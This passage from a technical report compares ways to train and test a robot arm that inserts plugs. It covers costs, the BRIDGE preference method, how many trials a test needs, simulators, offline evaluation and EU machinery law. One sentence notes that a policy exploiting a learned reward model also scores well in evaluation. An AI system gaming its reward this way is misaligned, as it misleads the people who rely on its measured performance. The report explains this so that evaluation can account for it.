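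The results depend on where the limits are set, although moderate changes mostly preserved the ranking of the policies. Simulators also calculate brief impacts imprecisely. In a small test on a real arm, people checked videos for two kinds of violation and found that 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe. The general limits would be far too loose for the plug. A 40-newton slam that scratches the socket is well below the 200-newton limit, so the owner has to set a limit that fits the part.

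### Whether offline preference training is safer

Offline training has the advantage that no half-trained policy moves the robot. In the constrained-learning example, the arm slammed the plug nearly 1,300 times before training began to discourage it, and training from a log would have avoided all of these impacts. During online training, an operator can reduce the danger by taking over, but that depends on the operator's reactions.

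Offline training doesn't show what the finished policy will do, though. Safe recordings are not enough to make a policy safe. NeurRAFT's planner learned only from successful paths and still produced collisions. Preference training also changes the policy on purpose, so the safety record of the controller that produced the log no longer applies. Suppose the new plug policy slams on 2% of attempts. Training causes no damage, but there is an 87% chance of at least one slam in the first 100 real attempts. A team that believes offline training has already made the policy safe may not have anyone watching those attempts.

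Offline training may still cause much less total damage than online training, so it is often the better choice for a fragile or dangerous machine. But it moves the remaining risk to the first deployment, which makes it important to have limits in place before the robot moves and to run supervised trials before normal production. With a working force limit of 20 newtons in its low-level controller, the arm would stop in the same 2% of attempts instead of scratching the socket.

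## Choosing a training route and testing the result

With a force limit in place, the owner of the plug arm can compare training routes by price. Each route needs robot time, human work and an allowance for damage, and each ends with a test on the real arm. The total cost is

(training hours + test hours) × (robot rate + supervisor rate + accident chance per hour × accident cost) + engineering hours × engineer rate + labelling hours × annotator rate

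The training and test hours are time spent on the physical robot, including resets. Engineering covers work on a reward, a simulator or a data pipeline.

### Four routes for the plug arm

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $40 an hour | Assumed: 40 parts an hour at $1 profit each |
| Supervisor | $30 an hour | Assumed |
| Accidents | $30 an hour | Assumed: 1% chance per hour, $3,000 each |
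| Engineer | $80 an hour | Assumed |
| Annotator | $20 an hour | Assumed |
| One attempt | 50 seconds | Assumed: 20 seconds of motion and 30 of resetting |
| One comparison | 7 seconds | Measured by Kadokawa and colleagues on videos of a walking robot |
| Final test | 299 attempts, 4.2 hours | Calculated below |

An hour on the robot therefore costs $100. The amount of work on each route is also assumed:

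- Real trials with success labels take a million control steps and 20 hours of engineering. A contact sensor supplies the labels.
- A simulator with a learned reward takes 120 hours of engineering, mostly to model the contact between plug and socket. It also needs 1,000 comparisons, and 5 hours on the arm to correct what the simulator got wrong.
- Logged data with comparisons takes 40 hours of engineering and 1,000 comparisons. The log is a free by-product of production.
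- Demonstrations refined by comparisons on the robot take 40 hours of engineering, 100 demonstrations and 300 comparisons, each between two new insertions.

| Route | Robot hours in training | Engineering hours | Labelling hours | Total, including the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trials, success labels | 69.4 | 20 | 0 | $8,960 |
| Simulator, learned reward | 5 | 120 | 1.9 | $10,550 |
| Logged data, comparisons | 0 | 40 | 1.9 | $3,650 |
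| Demonstrations, then comparisons on the robot | 9.7 | 40 | 0.6 | $4,600 |

Logged data come out cheapest, but changing one assumption can reverse the ranking.

| Change | New total for that route | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials take 10 hours | $3,020 | Real trials become cheapest |
| A good simulator exists, so engineering takes 20 hours | $2,550 | The simulator becomes cheapest |
| The team has to record the log, which takes 69.4 hours | $10,600 | Logged data become the most expensive |
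| The log needs 10,000 comparisons | $4,000 | None |

Real trials are cheapest if they take less than about 16 hours, which is realistic when the arm has demonstrations to learn from. In Liu and colleagues' test, HIL-SERL needed only 8 minutes with 20 demonstrations and a fixed starting position. The simulator is cheapest if its engineering takes less than about 34 hours. Demonstrations become cheaper than the log once the team has to record more than about nine hours of new data.

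If the accident rate is above about 1.8% per hour, real trials cost more than building the simulator. The cost of labels hardly matters, because even ten times as many labels would add only $350.

These totals assume that each route produces a policy that passes the test, but a log without recoveries from jams may not produce one. If the team then has to start again with demonstrations, at the full $4,600, trying the log first saves money on average only when the chance of failure is below about 21%. So it makes sense to check the log for these recoveries before paying for the engineering.

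### How BRIDGE combines demonstrations and comparisons

BRIDGE, the method of Macuglia and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of the last route:

1. Behavioural cloning learns a policy from n expert demonstrations. The same recordings train a model of how the world responds to actions.
2. Software draws a boundary around the clone and discards every policy whose rollouts would differ too much from the clone's.
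3. In each round, the software rules out policies that the answers so far show to be worse than others. From the rest, it picks the two whose comparison would reduce its uncertainty most, runs both and asks a person which rollout is better.

The boundary uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two probability distributions overlap:

distance² = 1 − Σ √(P(rollout) × Q(rollout))

P and Q give the probability of each possible rollout under the two policies. The distance is 0 if the policies behave identically and 1 if they have no rollout in common. Suppose only two rollouts are possible, a gentle insertion and a hard one, and the clone is gentle 90% of the time. A policy that is gentle 80% of the time is 0.10 from the clone, and one that always pushes hard is 0.83 from it. A boundary at 0.2 keeps the first policy and discards the second.

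Macuglia and colleagues prove a limit on regret, which is how far the compared policies fall short of the best one, added up over all rounds. Leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors, it has this form:

regret ≤ √T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(nγ)

T is the number of rounds of comparison. γ is the smallest nonzero probability that the expert visits a particular state and action at a given step, so it is small if the expert does some things only rarely. Regret grows with the number of rounds, but more slowly with more demonstrations. The table shows both terms for T = 100 and γ = 0.01.

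| Demonstrations | √T × √log(1 + T/n) | √T / √(nγ) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 | 31.6 | 47.1 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The bound shrinks because more demonstrations allow a tighter boundary around the set of policies. Any two policies within that boundary then behave alike, so running the worse one loses little. Once demonstrations far outnumber rounds, quadrupling the demonstrations halves the bound.

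The sums show how the bound changes, but they don't predict regret on a real robot. The theory's formula for the boundary is extremely cautious. No distance exceeds 1, so the boundary excludes nothing until it falls below 1. For the smallest problem in the paper, with five states, four actions and eight steps, the formula requires more than 100,000 demonstrations to reach that point at 95% confidence. The experiment on that problem used two demonstrations, so its boundary must have been much tighter than the one the formula gives.

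### What the simulated experiments show

Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on four tasks: this toy problem, a 4 × 4 grid, a two-jointed arm and a four-legged walker. They used 2 to 30 demonstrations, and a script answered the preference questions using the true reward. BRIDGE had lower total regret on all four tasks than behavioural cloning alone and than preference learning without the boundary.

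On the grid, they also measured the share of policies that stayed inside the boundary. Noise here is the chance that a random action replaced the expert's.

| Demonstrations | No noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

Good demonstrations narrowed the search a lot, but even 1,000 demonstrations with 20% noise barely helped. The mistakes a person makes when steering the plug arm differ from randomly generated ones, so the right column suggests only that sloppy demonstrations may save few comparisons.

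The experiments with the arm and the walker were also easier than training a robot. The software only had to pick a good policy from a prepared list of copies of the clone with small or large random changes. To describe each candidate, it averaged 200 simulated rollouts, which would take 2.8 hours on the plug arm. Each round then ran both policies in the chosen pair ten times, so 200 rounds would need 4,000 rollouts, or 56 hours on the plug arm. The full theory uses the learned model to estimate the candidates' behaviour instead, but these two experiments did not include that model.

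### Whether staying near the expert is safe

Macuglia and colleagues describe the cloned policy as safe and say the boundary keeps the robot out of unsafe regions, but this depends on three conditions.

The expert has to be safe, and the proof also assumes that the expert's policy is the best available. If the demonstrator presses too hard, policies that press too hard will lie near the centre of the bounded region. Gentler policies may lie outside it, so preference comparisons could not select them.

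BRIDGE scores each rollout as a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, so the designer has to know which features matter. In the two-jointed arm experiment, features closer to the true reward gave clearly better results. Choosing features is part of the work of writing a reward. If the plug arm's features include only the average contact force, comparisons can hardly teach it to distinguish a short slam from a long gentle push.

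The boundary also has to exclude dangerous behaviour, but it limits only how much a policy's rollouts differ overall from the clone's. Suppose the clone never slams the plug. With a boundary at 0.1, the software may still run a policy that slams it in up to 2% of attempts and otherwise behaves exactly like the clone. At 0.2, that percentage rises to almost 8%. A tighter boundary lowers the percentage but may exclude the best policy, which increased regret in the experiments.

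In BRIDGE, "safe" means probably similar to the expert. The method has no cost function for harm and enforces no safety constraint. The walker shows the problem. The team chose it partly because a cloned policy soon walks well but keeps a small chance of sudden catastrophic failure. The plug arm would therefore still need its force limit during the comparisons.

### How many trials a test needs

Whatever the training route, the finished policy has to run on the real arm before anyone can rely on it. If it fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, that chance has to be at most 5%:

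n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

This gives 299 trials without a failure for a failure rate of 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. At 50 seconds per trial, the tests take 4.2 and 41.6 hours. With the rates assumed above, the longer test costs about $4,160, more than everything else on the logged-data route.

A policy has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails 0.5% of the time meets the 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A policy that fails 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance. The team can allow one failure if it runs 473 trials instead, but it has to choose the rule before testing. Adding trials after a failure until the policy passes invalidates the 95% confidence level. Testing several policies also weakens it, because if three policies each fail 1% of the time, there is a 14% chance that at least one passes.

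The trials also have to be independent and resemble normal use. Running 299 attempts on one socket gives little evidence about how the robot will handle next month's sockets. The team should vary the sockets, plugs, starting positions and lighting as they vary in production, and test with the same safety filter that will run there. It should count stops triggered by the force limit separately from slams, because their consequences are very different.

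Comparing two policies can take even more trials. NVIDIA, which built the simulated benchmark RoboLab, gives the example of a policy that succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 70 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 80.5% to 95.9%. After 1,030 runs, it is still 88.0% to 91.8%. Many of the robot results in earlier sections come from 100 runs or fewer, which is enough to detect a large improvement but not to rank two good policies.

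The definition of success also needs care. In one RoboLab run, the robot put all the plastic bottles in a bin as instructed, but it also put in an orange. RoboLab therefore records dropped objects, collisions and wrong grasps as well as success. The equivalent for the plug is to record the peak force of every insertion.

### What can stand in for the real arm

Simulators, learned world models and old recordings can all reduce the number of policies that reach the final test. They can't replace it.

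A simulator can run thousands of attempts overnight and include situations too dangerous to stage with a real robot. This makes it useful for discarding weak policies and checking whether a change has broken something. But 299 simulated successes are evidence only of the failure rate in simulation. They are even weaker evidence if the policy trained in the same simulator, because a high score may then show only that the policy memorised the setup, as NVIDIA points out.

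World models that predict video remove the need to build a simulator, but they learn mostly from recordings of successful runs. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* that training on such data makes the models poor at predicting failures, which testing is meant to find. If a policy fails 10% of the time and the model wrongly predicts success in half of those cases, the predicted success rate is 95% instead of 90%.

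Tu and colleagues address this by altering the actions from successful runs, for example by closing the gripper too late or shifting the arm. The model generates several videos for each altered sequence. A scoring system rewards videos in which the robot follows the actions and the physics looks plausible, and further training makes the model more likely to generate such videos. This needs no recordings of real failures, and the team reports that the resulting model is useful for evaluating policies. But a video can look plausible and still be wrong about what would happen. For example, a plug could realistically jam or slide in, and the only way to find out which happens is to test it in the real socket.

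Offline evaluation estimates a new policy's performance from rollouts that an older controller produced. The simplest method, importance sampling, gives each logged rollout a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the logged action / old controller's probability)

Suppose an insertion involves one decision, whether to push hard or gently. The old controller pushes hard 10% of the time and the new policy 50%, so hard pushes get a weight of 5 and gentle ones 0.56. If hard pushes fail 20% of the time and gentle ones 1%, the logged failure rate is 2.9%. The weighted estimate for the new policy is 10.5%, which is its true failure rate.

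Reweighting the old controller's rollouts to evaluate a new one is unreliable when rollouts are long. If the new controller is 1.05 times as likely as the old one to choose each action in a 200-step rollout, that rollout gets a weight of about 17,000. If it is 0.95 times as likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A handful of rollouts then determine the whole estimate. If the old controller never pushed hard, its data can't show how a controller that pushes hard would perform. Other methods avoid these weights by learning to predict returns, but they have to extrapolate where the data is sparse. Using a learned reward in the estimate adds another error, since a policy that exploits the reward model will also score well in the evaluation.

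### A frozen policy and one that keeps learning

A test result applies only to the policy the team tested. If the arm keeps learning in production, the policy's weights soon differ from the tested ones. Repeating the 299 trials would take half a working day after every nightly update, so it is usually better to freeze the policy, collect data, and release a new version only when the improvement justifies another test.

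European law adds a further reason to keep learning separate from safety. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Its strictest category includes safety components that use machine learning to perform "safety functions" and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". When such a system is built into a machine, only the system itself falls into this category. A manufacturer can't certify these products without a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess them, as the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm.

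Whether a learned system falls into this category depends mainly on whether it performs a safety function. A neural network that decides when the arm must stop for a person could fall into it, but a policy that only inserts plugs doesn't appear to if a conventional controller limits the force and a guard keeps people away. The general safety requirements apply in both cases, even to a company that builds a machine for its own use. The regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and temporarily used in laboratories, but a production arm is unlikely to qualify just because it is learning.

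For controllers with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation also requires that the machine stay within its defined task and movement space and that it can be corrected at any time. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep those data for a year. Neither the machine nor an operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this explicitly applies during the learning phase too. The plug arm may therefore learn a new way to push, provided it does not learn to raise its own force limit.

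Freezing a learned safety component may not take it out of the strict category, because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that a system trained before deployment can still count as self-evolving if its design gives it the capability to adapt its behaviour from that learning, but this commercial reading isn't law. As of November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had published the first chapters of its own guide, but the drafting group hadn't fully approved the text on AI-supported safety functions. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding. A manufacturer with a frozen, learned safety component should therefore ask a notified body early instead of assuming that the component is exempt.

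The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the relationship between the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will move into the Machinery Regulation for machines, through further legislation due to apply by 2 August 2028.

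### When each route makes sense

Real trials with success labels suit tasks where completion is easy to recognize, resets are quick and mistakes do little damage. They are most attractive when a pretrained policy or a few demonstrations already get the arm close to success, and when the main difficulty is contact that no simulator reproduces well. If how the robot succeeds matters as much as whether it does, training also needs a force limit or preference comparisons.

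A simulator with a learned reward is the better choice when the movement is dangerous, the policy needs millions of steps and the physics is well understood. Merk and colleagues' acrobatic drone is one example. For a task like inserting a single plug into a tight socket, building the simulator could take longer than training the real arm.

Learning from people's comparisons of recorded robot behaviour works best when a factory has varied recordings, including mistakes and recoveries, and when people can judge some aspect of the behaviour that is hard to measure. Gaps in the recordings, such as missing recoveries from jams, are worth filling before the team buys labels.

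Demonstrations followed by comparisons on the robot are a sensible default when an operator can already do the task, no useful log exists and a few hours of supervised practice are feasible. FlowPRO provides the best evidence for this route on physical robots, though its comparison pairs came from operators' corrections rather than from people ranking two of the robot's own attempts. The route is a poor fit if the best behaviour differs greatly from anything the operator can demonstrate, because a policy that must stay close to the demonstrations will not learn it.
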